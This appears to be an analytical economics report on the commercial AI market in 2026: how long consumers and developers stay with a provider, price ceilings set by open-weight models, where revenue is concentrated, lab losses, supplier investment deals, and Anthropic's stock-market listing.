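Egan and colleagues used payment records from Fiserv, a company that processes card transactions, covering 174 million American consumers from January 2021 to April 2026. To capture people's main cards, their main analysis kept only months in which a person made at least 20 transactions, which left 82 million consumers (Nordqvist, 2026, *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*). The economists then identified payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot.

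Depending on the provider, between 20% and 45% of subscribers were still paying a year later. At a 10% discount rate, a dollar of yearly margin from such a customer is worth $1.11 to $1.54. Lisa compares this with business software, where the median company keeps 91% of its revenue from existing customers each year. At that rate, the same dollar would be worth $5.26. The comparison is loose because companies cancel software less readily than individuals do, but it means an AI lab can afford less than a third as much subsidy per dollar of yearly margin as a business software company.

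Switching rose around major model releases. Many people paid for more than one service, though this became less common as the models improved. Egan and colleagues attribute that decline to the products becoming more alike rather than to growing loyalty. Their statistical model separates how much a person likes AI in general from how much they like a particular provider. They find that someone who values OpenAI's product tends to value Anthropic's as well, and that preferences for a particular provider are comparatively small. As the products converge, a second subscription adds little, so people hold one at a time and switch when something better comes out. The researchers expect this to keep prices down unless one lab's quality pulls well ahead.

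The four economists' records don't include free use or company accounts. A person who cancels may come back, or may keep using the free version, so that the lab keeps the user but loses the revenue. One of the economists is a paid consultant to Fiserv, a payment processor with no obvious stake in the result.

*Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* gives a milder picture, using app-store data on seven AI assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. Major launches coincided with growth in the whole category, and the leading apps seemed to take few users from one another. But a fast-growing market can hide a good deal of switching. The card data are better evidence on this point because they track the same person across providers.

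OpenAI still has by far the largest consumer base. In April 2026, 2.4% of the consumers in the card data paid OpenAI and 0.5% paid Anthropic. At the start of the year, consumer subscriptions brought in about 60% of OpenAI's revenue and roughly 20% of Anthropic's. OpenAI therefore depends most on consumers, and this evidence suggests they are the customers who leave most easily.

### Developers change models quickly and labs more slowly

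Much of the evidence on developers comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can reach hundreds of models through one connection and switch between them by editing a line of code. Andrey Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that a new model on OpenRouter gains users quickly and levels off within weeks. Some releases mostly brought in new demand, while others mostly took demand from existing models.

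In later work, Fradkin, Demirer and colleagues added data from Microsoft's Azure cloud and found that a leading model usually kept first place for only a few months. The ten most popular models of December 2025 had held 20% of the market four months earlier, and none of them existed ten months earlier. Turnover has not slowed since. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports that a model's half-life on Vercel's service was about six weeks in late 2026.

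Customers who switch models may stay with the same lab. Demirer and colleagues found that each new version of Anthropic's Sonnet took its users mostly from older versions of Sonnet. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share on OpenRouter at some point in 2025, but the lead changed less often than every six weeks.

Between mid-2023 and mid-2025, the share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% to 50%. Most of these firms put over 90% of their use on a single model, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as experimenting on the side. These figures may understate how many firms divide their spending between labs. They come from Azure, which did not sell Anthropic's models in that period, so they would miss any Claude use that firms bought elsewhere. Ramp's data cover payments to every lab, and its *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner*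 (2026) reports that 52% of the businesses paying either OpenAI or Anthropic paid both.

Researchers disagree about how well OpenRouter represents the whole market. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of its traffic, treats it as a representative cross-section of use. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) argues that it leaves out large companies with negotiated contracts, and that its buyers are the most sensitive to price and quality because they chose a marketplace that makes it easy to switch providers. The second view is more convincing, so OpenRouter's figures are best read as showing how quickly customers switch when switching is very easy.

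### How OpenAI lost its lead in business sales

Ramp's monthly index covers more than 85,000 American businesses and counts a firm as a lab's customer if it paid the lab anything that month (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). OpenAI's share of these businesses peaked at 36.8% in December 2025 and fell to 32.3% by April 2026. Anthropic's share nearly quadrupled in the year to April, reaching 34.4%, and rose more than six percentage points in March alone. Ramp reports that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI vendor.

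At the same time, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue, making $11.6 billion in the second quarter to OpenAI's $6.7 billion. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses*, attributes Anthropic's lead to Claude Code's success with large companies and notes that ChatGPT's growth had stalled. Coding matters this much because engineering teams account for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department.

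OpenAI then recovered some ground. In August, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reported that Ramp's data had begun to move back in OpenAI's favour. In the third quarter, OpenAI's revenue grew about as fast as Anthropic's. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic slowed partly because customers disliked three successive versions of Opus, and because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. A lab can also replace a weak release quickly. Woolf calls GPT-6 Sol, released on 22 September, a "dud", and OpenAI brought out a successor a week later.

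Businesses on Ramp spent 6.2% less with OpenAI in November than in October and 5.5% more with Anthropic, according to *Addressing myths on business AI spend* (Kharazian, 2026). Anthropic's sales to these businesses therefore rose about 12% relative to OpenAI's, and six such months would double the ratio between them. Thanksgiving lowered spending generally, so November may exaggerate the trend.

Ramp's shares count businesses, so a firm that pays $20 counts as much as one that pays $1 million. Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue going to the two labs. The shares may also not be comparable over time. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) reports that both labs' shares rose nearly seven points in one month, to 41% for Anthropic and 39% for OpenAI in May. By October they had reached 44.8% and 40.6%. Since only 56.8% of the businesses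 paid for any AI, at least half of those must have been paying both labs. SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, reached 6.3%, up 2.2 points in a month, and Kharazian expects it to put further pressure on prices.

### The ceiling that open-weight models put on prices

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained model, so anyone with suitable chips can run it or sell access to it. Some of these models have more than 20 sellers, which pushes their price towards the cost of running them.

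A closed lab can charge more than an open model costs, but only by as much as its extra quality is worth to the customer. Suppose a task costs $1 on an open model, and a better closed model saves $5 of an employee's time. The lab can charge up to $6. If the next open model closes half the gap, the lab can charge at most $3.50. PitchBook's analyst note *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) puts the half-life of a lead on benchmark tests at six to twelve months. The lab in Amodei's example needed four months to earn back its training bill, so it would do so before its maximum price fell that far.

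At the prices the Chinese lab DeepSeek set for its V4 Flash model in April, the example session would have cost $0.42. It would have cost $9.00 on OpenAI's small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, when that model appeared in June. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% in July. Woolf notes that without the cut, Luna would have lost to another DeepSeek model on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task. Stenlund (2026, *Priskrig mellan ChatGPT och Anthropic*) also links the summer's price cuts to the business customers that DeepSeek and another Chinese lab, Moonshot, were winning in the United States and Europe.

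Yet few American businesses seem to have switched to open models. Kharazian puts them at 1% of AI spending on Ramp, excluding models that firms run on their own machines. Demirer and colleagues found that open models were about 90% cheaper than closed ones of similar quality but handled less than 30% of the tokens on OpenRouter. The two findings are fairly close, since 30% of the tokens at a tenth of the price would be only about 4% of the spending. Kharazian compares open models to low-cost airlines, which hold down the big carriers' fares by more than their own share of passengers would suggest.

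A student thesis at New York University, Lisk (2026), seems to point the other way. Using 27 weeks of OpenRouter data, Lisk estimated that when one product's price rises by 1%, sales of another product of the same type, open or closed, rise by about 0.13%, while sales of a product of the other type rise by only 0.008%. So buyers rarely switch between open and closed models over price. But the estimate is fragile because posted prices barely moved in those weeks. Buyers would also rarely switch if the closed labs had already cut prices far enough to keep their customers.

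The ceiling limits prices most for cheap models. The Toulouse economists' model predicts that buyers with simple needs will go to open models and buyers with demanding ones will stay with the premium product, so a closed lab should cut its prices for those in between. That is roughly what happened in 2026, when prices for Luna and Sol fell sharply while the largest models kept their headline price of $10 for input and $50 for output. Customers also shift their spending toward expensive models as they gain experience. Kharazian found that models priced above $15 per million output tokens account for 25% of a firm's AI spending at the start and 64% by its twenty-first month.

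### What might keep a customer

A chatbot's memory of its user makes it harder for the user to switch, and a lab can build it cheaply. ChatGPT has stored facts about its users since 2024, yet retention in the card data is still low. Google has more user data to draw on. Since January 2026 it has been connecting its Gemini chatbot to users' Gmail, photos, YouTube and search activity, a history that rivals can't easily copy. The card data end in April, too early to test whether this keeps customers.

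PitchBook makes a stronger claim about integration with company software. It argues that Claude Code is part of the systems large companies use to test and release software, and of their compliance rules, so a better rival model would not dislodge it. PitchBook puts Claude Code's share of coding by large companies at 54%, but a large share doesn't show that customers would find it hard to leave. The same engineering teams have switched quickly before, which is how Anthropic took the lead. Woolf adds that independent coding tools let a programmer try another lab's model with a toggle. Anthropic has made those tools less attractive. According to Ramp, its subscriptions no longer cover use through other companies' tools, so a customer who wants the cheap flat rate has to use Anthropic's own agent.

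An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls the company's business revenue repeatable but not necessarily contractual. In April, more than 1,000 customers were each spending at a rate above $1 million a year. But in June, business leaders told Axios, in *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), that they were worried about the size of their AI bills. One of them, Matt Rogers of the appliance maker Mill, described the risk of large customers moving to cheaper models as "existential".

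Companies probably keep AI customers most reliably when the assistant comes with products those customers already use. Google can put Gemini on Android phones and includes it in Workspace, its office software, and Microsoft builds Copilot into its own office software. A company that already pays for the office software has no separate AI purchase to reconsider. The evidence is thin because bundled use is hard to measure. Only 4.5% of businesses on Ramp paid Google for AI in April, but that figure leaves out those that got Gemini with Workspace.

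Customers' usage might also improve a lab's product, if the lab can train on it. Egan and colleagues note that labs generally don't train on business customers' data, which would make consumers the main source of such training data and give OpenAI the advantage. That advantage has not been decisive so far, since Anthropic took the lead in business sales with about a fifth as many paying consumers as OpenAI.

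Customers who receive AI as part of software they already use look most likely to stay, and they are mainly customers of Google and Microsoft. Large companies that have tested a model thoroughly inside their own systems should switch more slowly than the developers on OpenRouter, though their spending can shift within a quarter, as it did in 2026. Individual subscribers and small developers leave easily. Most of the business revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic have at stake comes from a small group of technology, finance and technical-services firms. Many of these firms are backed by venture capital, and they tend to make the same choices at the same time.

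## Who pays for AI, and which companies lose money

More than a billion people use chatbots, and most of them pay nothing. Most revenue comes from a few thousand companies that run AI agents for hours at a time, so how much a lab loses depends a lot on which of these groups it serves.

### How many chatbot users pay

In early December 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying ones. Counting both individual and business users, the number of payers had grown about 70% since February, from about 59 million, and their share of weekly users had risen from 6.6% to 8.3%. The 50 million subscribers OpenAI reported in February can't be compared directly with the new figure, because Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, points out that they were all individuals, while the new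 figure includes business accounts. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news brief, adds that OpenAI also had 9 million paying business users in February.

At the start of 2026, consumer subscriptions made up about 60% of OpenAI's annualised revenue of a little over $20 billion. That is roughly $12 billion from 50 million people, or $20 a month each, the price of ChatGPT's standard plan. Averaged over all 900 million weekly users, it is about $13 a year each. If all 100 million paying users in December spent $20 a month, they would bring in $24 billion a year, less than half of OpenAI's $50 billion run rate. Some pay much more, but others are on the cheaper Go plan. Most of OpenAI's growth in 2026 probably came from customers who pay by use.

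OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people on its individual plans, free and paid, use ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks the longer they have it. Heavier use brings in more money only if it leads people to subscribe or see more advertisements.

Google's Gemini app passed one billion monthly users in August, according to Sacra. Comparing that figure with ChatGPT's weekly count favors Gemini, because a monthly count includes people who open the app only once a month. Google bundles Gemini subscriptions with storage and other services, so the revenue from Gemini alone is hard to isolate.

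Anthropic has a much smaller consumer business. Nate Elliott, an analyst at the market research firm Emarketer, called Claude "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform" in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Still, Anthropic has about 40 million customers who each spent less than $100,000 in the year to September. They supplied 26% of its revenue, or about $9.2 billion, an average of $230 each. These customers include small businesses and independent developers as well as subscribers.

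### What a free user costs, and what advertising brings in

OpenAI does not publish the cost of serving free users, but its token prices allow a rough estimate. *ChatGPT付费用户5000万多吗*, a Chinese technology column (数码速览, 2026), reports that OpenAI cut the price of its small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%, and eleven days later made it the default model for free users and removed the limit on text chats.

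Suppose a free user sends 100 messages a month, and for each one Luna reads 2,000 tokens and writes 400. At list prices of $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written, that costs about 9 cents a month, or a little over $1 a year. For 1.1 billion free users, the total is about $1.2 billion a year. At Luna's June prices, it would have been $5.8 billion. The price cut and the unlimited chats are probably connected, because if the lower price reflects a lower cost, OpenAI could afford to drop the limit.

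The same update gave free users a "Think" button, which makes the model reason at length before it answers. If these answers use ten times as many tokens, a user who always pressed the button would cost over $6 a year to serve. Images, voice and agents would add to the cost.

OpenAI pays for some of this with advertising. Sarah Friar, its finance chief, said in early December that ads had reached an annualized run rate of $3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). That figure followed a spike on Cyber Monday, 30 November, so it may reflect a holiday peak. The run rate was $1 billion in August and $2 billion before the holidays.

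The $2 billion pace is the better guide, and it works out to about $1.80 a year for each free user. That would cover the plain text chats in the example and let the user press the Think button on about one message in seven. Advertising may therefore already cover the cost of light users, but it pays for little else, since $2 billion is only 4% of OpenAI's run rate.

ChatGPT's advertising revenue could grow a lot. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, took in about $200 billion in 2025, nearly all of it from advertising, or $57 for each of its roughly 3.5 billion daily users. A tenth of that from each of ChatGPT's weekly users would be almost $7 billion a year. But people scroll past dozens of ads in a social feed, while a chatbot gives one answer at a time, and users trust it less if the answer looks paid for.

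Consumers alone are unlikely to produce the growth that OpenAI expects. The company forecasts revenue of about $105 billion in 2027, up from $35 billion in 2026, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026). To earn that much while growing at a steady rate from a $50 billion run rate, it would have to reach a run rate of about $190 billion by the end of 2027. Another 100 million subscribers at $20 a month would supply $24 billion of the extra $140 billion, and nearly all the rest would have to come from businesses. OpenAI's revenue in late 2026 was already running almost 20% below its internal projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

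### What the business surveys measured

Three surveys give quite different impressions of how far AI has spread at work, largely because they count different things.

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI recently. About a quarter have, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), and the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. The survey records a yes or no for each firm, so a plumber who drafts invoices with a free chatbot counts as much as a bank with 10,000 licences. It doesn't show whether firms paid for the AI they used.

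In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of US employees said they used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, and 16% said they used it every day. Fewer than a third of the people who use AI at work use it daily. The share of employees using AI is higher than the Census share of firms partly because large firms, which employ many people, adopt AI more often than small ones, and partly because some employees use chatbots without telling their managers.

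In *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. Even a tiny effect counts, and managers are guessing when they attribute profit to one tool. McKinsey also sells advice on adopting AI, so it has no obvious reason to understate the benefits. The share stayed flat during a year when models got much better, which suggests that many firms have not yet changed how they work.

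Ramp's payment data measure spending, which the surveys do not. In October, 56.8% of businesses on Ramp paid for AI, more than twice the share of firms that the Census found using it. Ramp's customers include many young technology companies, so they are a poor sample of American business but a good sample of the firms from which the labs earn most.

### Why a few customers supply most of the money

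Suppose 1,000 firms answer the Census question about AI use and 250 say yes. Of those, 240 each buy 20 chatbot subscriptions at $20 a month, or $4,800 a year. The other ten run coding agents all day and pay $1 million a year each. The 240 firms pay about $1.2 million in total and the ten pay $10 million, so 1% of the firms surveyed supply about 90% of the revenue. If those ten firms doubled their spending, the survey's adoption rate would still be 25%.

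Anthropic's revenue is similarly concentrated. In the year to September 2026, the 11,900 customers that spent at least $100,000 supplied $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, according to Sacra's figures from the prospectus. They spent about $2.2 million each on average, nearly 10,000 times as much as the average small customer. About 250 of them spent more than $10 million, according to Rijo. The five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion each on average.

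Pricing explains part of the gap. A flat plan for an office worker costs an employer about $20 a month whether the worker asks two questions a day or fifty, while a programmer's agent is usually billed by the token. One long session on Claude Opus 5.5 costs $24 at list prices, as in the earlier example, so a session every working day costs about $500 a month, 25 times as much as the office subscription.

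The type of work also matters. Programmers can run tests to check whether an agent's code works, so a company can give agents long coding tasks and check the results quickly. When AI drafts a contract or a sales plan, someone has to read it to judge it, which takes up much of the time saved.

Heavy users have also increased their spending quickly. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that the customers it had a year earlier now spend, as a group, about nine times what they spent then. Its quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold over that year, so most of the growth seems to have come from those customers.

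These numbers are consistent with both optimistic and sceptical forecasts. If other firms come to use AI the way software companies do, most of the market is still untapped. If coding is unusual, Anthropic has already signed up many of the customers who will ever spend this much. McKinsey's flat 37% slightly favours the sceptical view, but it describes 2026, and the labs are signing contracts for the 2030s.

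Depending on a few large customers is risky, although Anthropic is becoming less dependent on them. Its top five customers supplied 21% of revenue in the third quarter, down from an implied 29% or so in the first half. Anthropic may also lose revenue from customers who break its usage rules. It estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found were doing so, Nolan reports. Over nine months that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, more than the company's operating loss for the same period.

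### Which labs lose money, and why

AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reported after the company's third-quarter results that Anthropic, like its rivals, was still unprofitable. The $104 billion net loss it cited for the first nine months came mostly from the revaluation of convertible notes, but no stand-alone model developer with public accounts is making a profit.

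The table compares losses per dollar of revenue. The smaller labs' figures are from 2025, so the table also gives OpenAI's and Anthropic's results for that year.

| Company | Period | Revenue | Loss | Loss per $1 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Third quarter of 2025 | $107 million | $1.46 billion (net) | $13.60 |
| Zhipu | First half of 2025 | About $26 million | About $240 million (adjusted) | $9.20 |
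| MiniMax | Nine months of 2025 | $53 million | $186 million (adjusted) | $3.50 |
| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | $1.2 billion | $2.1 billion (operating) | $1.80 |
| OpenAI | 2025 | $13.1 billion | $20.9 billion (operating) | $1.60 |
| OpenAI | Third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $13.5 billion (operating) | $1.35 |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $0.7 billion (operating) | $0.04 |

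Smaller labs tend to lose more per dollar of revenue, though xAI is an exception. A competitive model costs roughly the same to develop however many people buy it, so a lab with few customers has little revenue to cover the cost. The loss measures differ, however, because the Chinese labs' adjusted losses exclude share-based pay and changes in the value of investors' shares. Including these would make their losses larger.

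Zhipu, a Beijing lab that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, loses money mainly because of its research spending. It sells mostly to Chinese companies and public bodies that install its models on their own machines. According to its listing prospectus, it had half of its revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers in the first half of 2025, a better margin than OpenAI's. But it spent more than eight times its revenue on research, so its loss would have been nearly as large even if serving customers had cost nothing.

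MiniMax, a Shanghai lab that listed a day later, has many consumer users but earns little from them. About 70% of its revenue came from apps such as Talkie, where people chat with invented characters, and Hailuo, which makes videos. Its prospectus reports 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, of whom 1.8 million paid. The apps took in about $38 million, or 15 cents per user per month, and the company kept less than 5% of that after direct costs. It kept about 69% of revenue from its smaller business of selling model access to developers. MiniMax also spent $180 million on research, so higher margins on its apps alone would not have made it profitable.

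xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, lost $1.46 billion on $107 million of revenue in the third quarter of 2025, as Bloomberg reported the following January. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, absorbed it a month after that. The combined business now also earns money as Anthropic's landlord, and one month's rent at the full rate of $1.25 billion is nearly twelve times what xAI earned in that whole quarter. The rent could make SpaceX's AI division look much healthier without a single new customer for its Grok models. It also depends on a competitor that can leave on 90 days' notice.

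Mistral, the French lab, sells mainly to European companies and governments, some of which want a supplier outside the United States and China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that its annualized revenue had passed $400 million, up from $20 million a year earlier. Mistral is private and does not publish quarterly results, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that growth depended on operating at a loss.

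In 2025, OpenAI spent more on research than it made in revenue. It lost money even before counting research costs, partly because it serves hundreds of millions of free users.

### Companies that resell other labs' models

Many AI companies don't train their own large models. They buy tokens from a lab, build a product such as a coding tool or legal assistant around the lab's model, and charge customers for it. They spend little on research, so when they lose money, it is often because serving customers costs more than those customers pay.

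The earlier coding session shows how thin resellers' margins can be. The session costs a reseller $24 at the list price of Opus 5.5, but it costs a lab with an 85% gross margin about $3.60. If both offer a $20 monthly plan, the reseller loses money on the first session, while the lab can cover five. A large reseller may negotiate a discount, but even at half price it loses money on a customer who runs two sessions a month.

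Microsoft lost money early on with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's models. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that Microsoft charged $10 a month and lost more than $20 a month on the average user, while some heavy users cost it $80 a month. Microsoft could absorb the loss, but a startup has to cover it with money from investors, and each new heavy user makes the loss larger.

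Resellers can limit their losses by charging by use, as the coding tool Cursor began to do in 2025, when it replaced a fixed allowance of requests on its $20 plan with a budget for model costs. Many customers were angry, and the company apologised for how it had handled the change and offered refunds. Resellers can also replace an expensive model with a cheaper one. According to Sacra, Cursor built its own coding model, Composer 2.5, on an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, which saved it most of the cost of training one from scratch.

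A company whose AI supplier starts competing with it can also change suppliers. Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. A lab that moves into its customers' markets can undercut them on cost, but it may lose their business.

The price cuts of 2026 helped resellers, at least for a while. A reseller that charged $30 for the example session would have lost $12.50 on it at July's Opus 5 prices and earned $6 at September's Opus 5.5 prices. But rival resellers pay the same lower prices, so competition should push them all to pass much of the saving on to customers.

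### The business customers that nearly paid for a lab

Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, is the strongest evidence that AI companies don't have to lose money. Within a year, its loss fell from $1.80 to 4 cents per dollar of revenue. It made a profit in the first half of 2026 by its adjusted measure, which excludes stock-based compensation and donations.

Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, as its operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion. Its adjusted margin fell from 19% to 15%, although Nolan notes that adjusted profit rose slightly, to about $2.5 billion. Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus to expect further losses. Its accounts show that a lab's sales can come close to covering the cost of both serving customers and doing research, but one quarter of operating profit, the second of 2026, is too little to show that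 they can keep doing so as the research budget grows.

Those accounts are also evidence that large software teams want to pay for AI, which weakens a common explanation, that the industry loses money because few people do. The problem for other labs is that Anthropic and OpenAI already serve most of those teams, and consumers, whom any lab can reach with a free app, pay little.

### Whether demand is waiting for supply

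Lab executives often explain slow growth differently, saying that customers want more AI than the labs can serve. Friar has argued that OpenAI would have grown faster with more compute. If she is right, the low share of paying users and the flat run rate are partly due to usage limits and slow service, and new data centres will bring in revenue as they open.

Anthropic's third quarter seems to support this, since a company with idle chips would not have rented $5.0 billion of expensive short-term compute. But research contributed to the shortage along with customer demand. If Anthropic's gross margin was still about 85%, it needed roughly $2.5 billion of compute to serve the quarter's sales, and its long-term contracts and other sources supplied $4.9 billion. In that case, it could have served every customer without the short-term compute by cutting back on research.

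Prices are a better test of whether there is a shortage. A seller with more buyers than it can serve normally raises its price, or at least holds it, but OpenAI and Anthropic cut theirs repeatedly between July and September. These cuts do not rule out a shortage, because a lab might accept lower prices to win customers before its rivals do. OpenAI also lifted the limit on free text chats, which is further evidence against a shortage, though a small model like Luna uses few chips.

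The explanation probably fits some customers better than others. Companies running coding agents on the largest models may well have wanted more compute than the labs could supply in the summer of 2026. But the roughly 1.1 billion people who use ChatGPT each week without paying can already chat as much as they like, so more data centres alone will not persuade them to subscribe.

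## Where the money comes from

OpenAI and Anthropic need outside money until their revenue catches up with their compute contracts, and OpenAI needs it sooner. Dina reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. In July, OpenAI projected that it would burn a total of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. If that total still holds, it leaves $193 billion for the last three years, or about $64 billion a year. OpenAI would then be burning cash faster in those years than it is now, even with the tenfold revenue growth described in *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* (Shilov, 2026).

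Anthropic has much more financial slack. Mowshowitz calculated from its October prospectus that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Its stock-market listing then brought in another $117.6 billion before fees, raising its cash to about $249 billion. Even if every customer left, that would cover its contracted compute bills for roughly two and a half years, not counting staff costs. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, warned that the company would probably run through its cash quickly if it couldn't raise more soon. On these figures, that would happen only if sales collapsed or the company signed a great many new compute contracts.

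### Venture capital and sovereign funds

Venture capital funded the labs' early years. As the rounds grew, sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's savings and can wait longer for a return, supplied more of the money. Singapore's GIC, for example, co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026. In late May Anthropic raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). Investors in that round had gained roughly 40% on paper by the November listing, after allowing for the new shares.

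These investors receive no interest, and a lab that spends everything on compute pays no dividends. They make money only if somebody later pays more for their shares, so they care more about growth than about this year's loss.

PitchBook (2026) compares the labs by dividing each one's annualised revenue by the total capital it has raised. Before Anthropic published its prospectus, this ratio was 0.37 for Anthropic and 0.16 for OpenAI. The measure treats money raised as money spent, and PitchBook describes the $126.8 billion Anthropic had raised as "deployed". By Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic had used up only about $10 billion. Dividing its $47 billion of annualised revenue in May by that amount gives a ratio of nearly 5.

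### Suppliers that are also investors

Some of the labs' largest shareholders also sell them compute. In February 2026 OpenAI announced investments of $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from Nvidia and $30 billion from the Japanese investment group SoftBank. Amazon and Nvidia are also its suppliers. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have invested in Anthropic.

A supplier that invests in a lab hopes to profit both from its shares and from what it sells to the lab. The supplier may also want a prominent customer for a new product. According to the investment firm InterCapital, Anthropic's contract with Amazon covers Trainium, Amazon's own chip, which competes with Nvidia's.

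Amazon's dealings with Anthropic show how money moves through such an arrangement.

1. Between 2023 and 2025, Amazon paid Anthropic $8.0 billion for convertible notes, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Amazon swapped cash for an asset and reported no revenue.
2. Anthropic agreed to buy more than $100 billion of compute from Amazon over ten years. Amazon still has no revenue from this, but a signed contract adds to a supplier's backlog, the sales it has agreed and not yet delivered. Investors treat a growing backlog as a sign of growing demand.
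3. Amazon builds the data centres. As it meets milestones for delivering compute, a credit facility for Anthropic opens. The facility expires thirty months after Anthropic's listing, which means May 2029.
4. Anthropic uses the compute and pays for it out of a single pool of money from customers, investors and lenders. Amazon reports the payments as cloud revenue.
5. Anthropic's valuation rises and Amazon reports a gain on its stake, as in the quarter when it booked $12.3 billion. Amazon also has an option to invest up to $5.0 billion more.

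One customer therefore adds to Amazon's backlog, its revenue and its profit, and part of the customer's money came from Amazon.

The arrangement can be ordinary vendor finance, in which a seller lends or invests money so that a customer can buy. Carmakers lend to car buyers, and aircraft makers help airlines pay for planes. A supplier knows the product and the customer better than a bank does, so it may sensibly take a risk that a bank would refuse. Amazon's $8.0 billion and the $5.0 billion option together come to only 12% of the $110 billion Anthropic now owes it, leaving aside the credit facility, so customers or other investors have to supply the rest.

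The case against these deals is that a supplier can report a profit on a sale before anyone knows whether the deal made money. Suppose a supplier invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends it all on compute that costs the supplier $6 billion to provide. The supplier reports $10 billion of revenue and $4 billion of profit. In cash it is $6 billion worse off, and it owns shares that it bought for $10 billion. If the shares turn out to be worth more than $6 billion, the supplier has made money. If they turn out to be worthless, it has lost $6 billion on a deal for which it reported a $4 billion profit.

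The money can also circulate less visibly. A startup that spends Amazon's promotional credits on Claude is buying from Anthropic with Amazon's money, and Anthropic then pays Amazon for compute.

The best test of the two readings is whether customers' money covers a lab's purchases. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 1.77 times its compute bill, and most of what investors had put in was still in the bank, so its suppliers' investments can't have created much of its demand for compute. But OpenAI had $13 billion in revenue in 2025 and spent $34 billion, so its purchases from suppliers depended heavily on investors, some of whom were those suppliers. For both labs, the backlog is less certain than the revenue because it depends on money that customers have not yet agreed to spend.

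### How much Anthropic's listing raised

News outlets published very different sums for Anthropic's listing in November 2026. The company's closing announcement shows that all the shares sold for $83 and that the sums differ only in which shares they include (Anthropic, 2026).

| Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $68 billion | The 825 million shares that Anthropic and its cofounders first offered |
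| $81 billion | The 980 million shares in the enlarged sale |
| $93.5 billion | The enlarged sale plus 147 million extra shares that the banks running it had the option to buy |
| $119.5 billion | All of these plus $26.0 billion of shares sold privately to seven companies |
| $117.6 billion | The part that went to Anthropic, before fees |

The cofounders received the remaining $2 billion or so. Some reports give a total of "more than $100 billion" because they include the private sale, while others give $81 billion because they exclude both the private sale and the banks' extra shares. The private buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, all of which make chips or rent out compute. They supplied 22% of Anthropic's proceeds and paid the same price as the public, which makes it harder to argue that suppliers inflated the valuation.

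Demand from other investors was strong. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*, reports that orders reached nearly seven times the shares on offer and that the price was above the planned range of $70 to $78. Anthropic's IPO raised more money than any previous listing, including SpaceX's $86.2 billion IPO in June, although SpaceX's valuation was higher at $1.77 trillion.

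Investors had nonetheless expected $2 trillion over the summer. By the time of the sale, the Nasdaq 100 had fallen 13% from its October peak, and Nvidia had just lost its chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a scandal. Ortutay reports that several technology companies had abandoned their own listings. In early December Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion.

Shareholders in a listed company can sell on any trading day. In its prospectus, Anthropic asked investors not to see the purchase "in purely transactional terms" and said it would balance profit against the public good. Those who stay for the mission may be patient, but the share price will also depend on other investors.

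### OpenAI's stalled round

OpenAI has been trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had already cut that target, and it has given investors more time to decide. The money would cover about six months of the cash it expects to burn in 2027.

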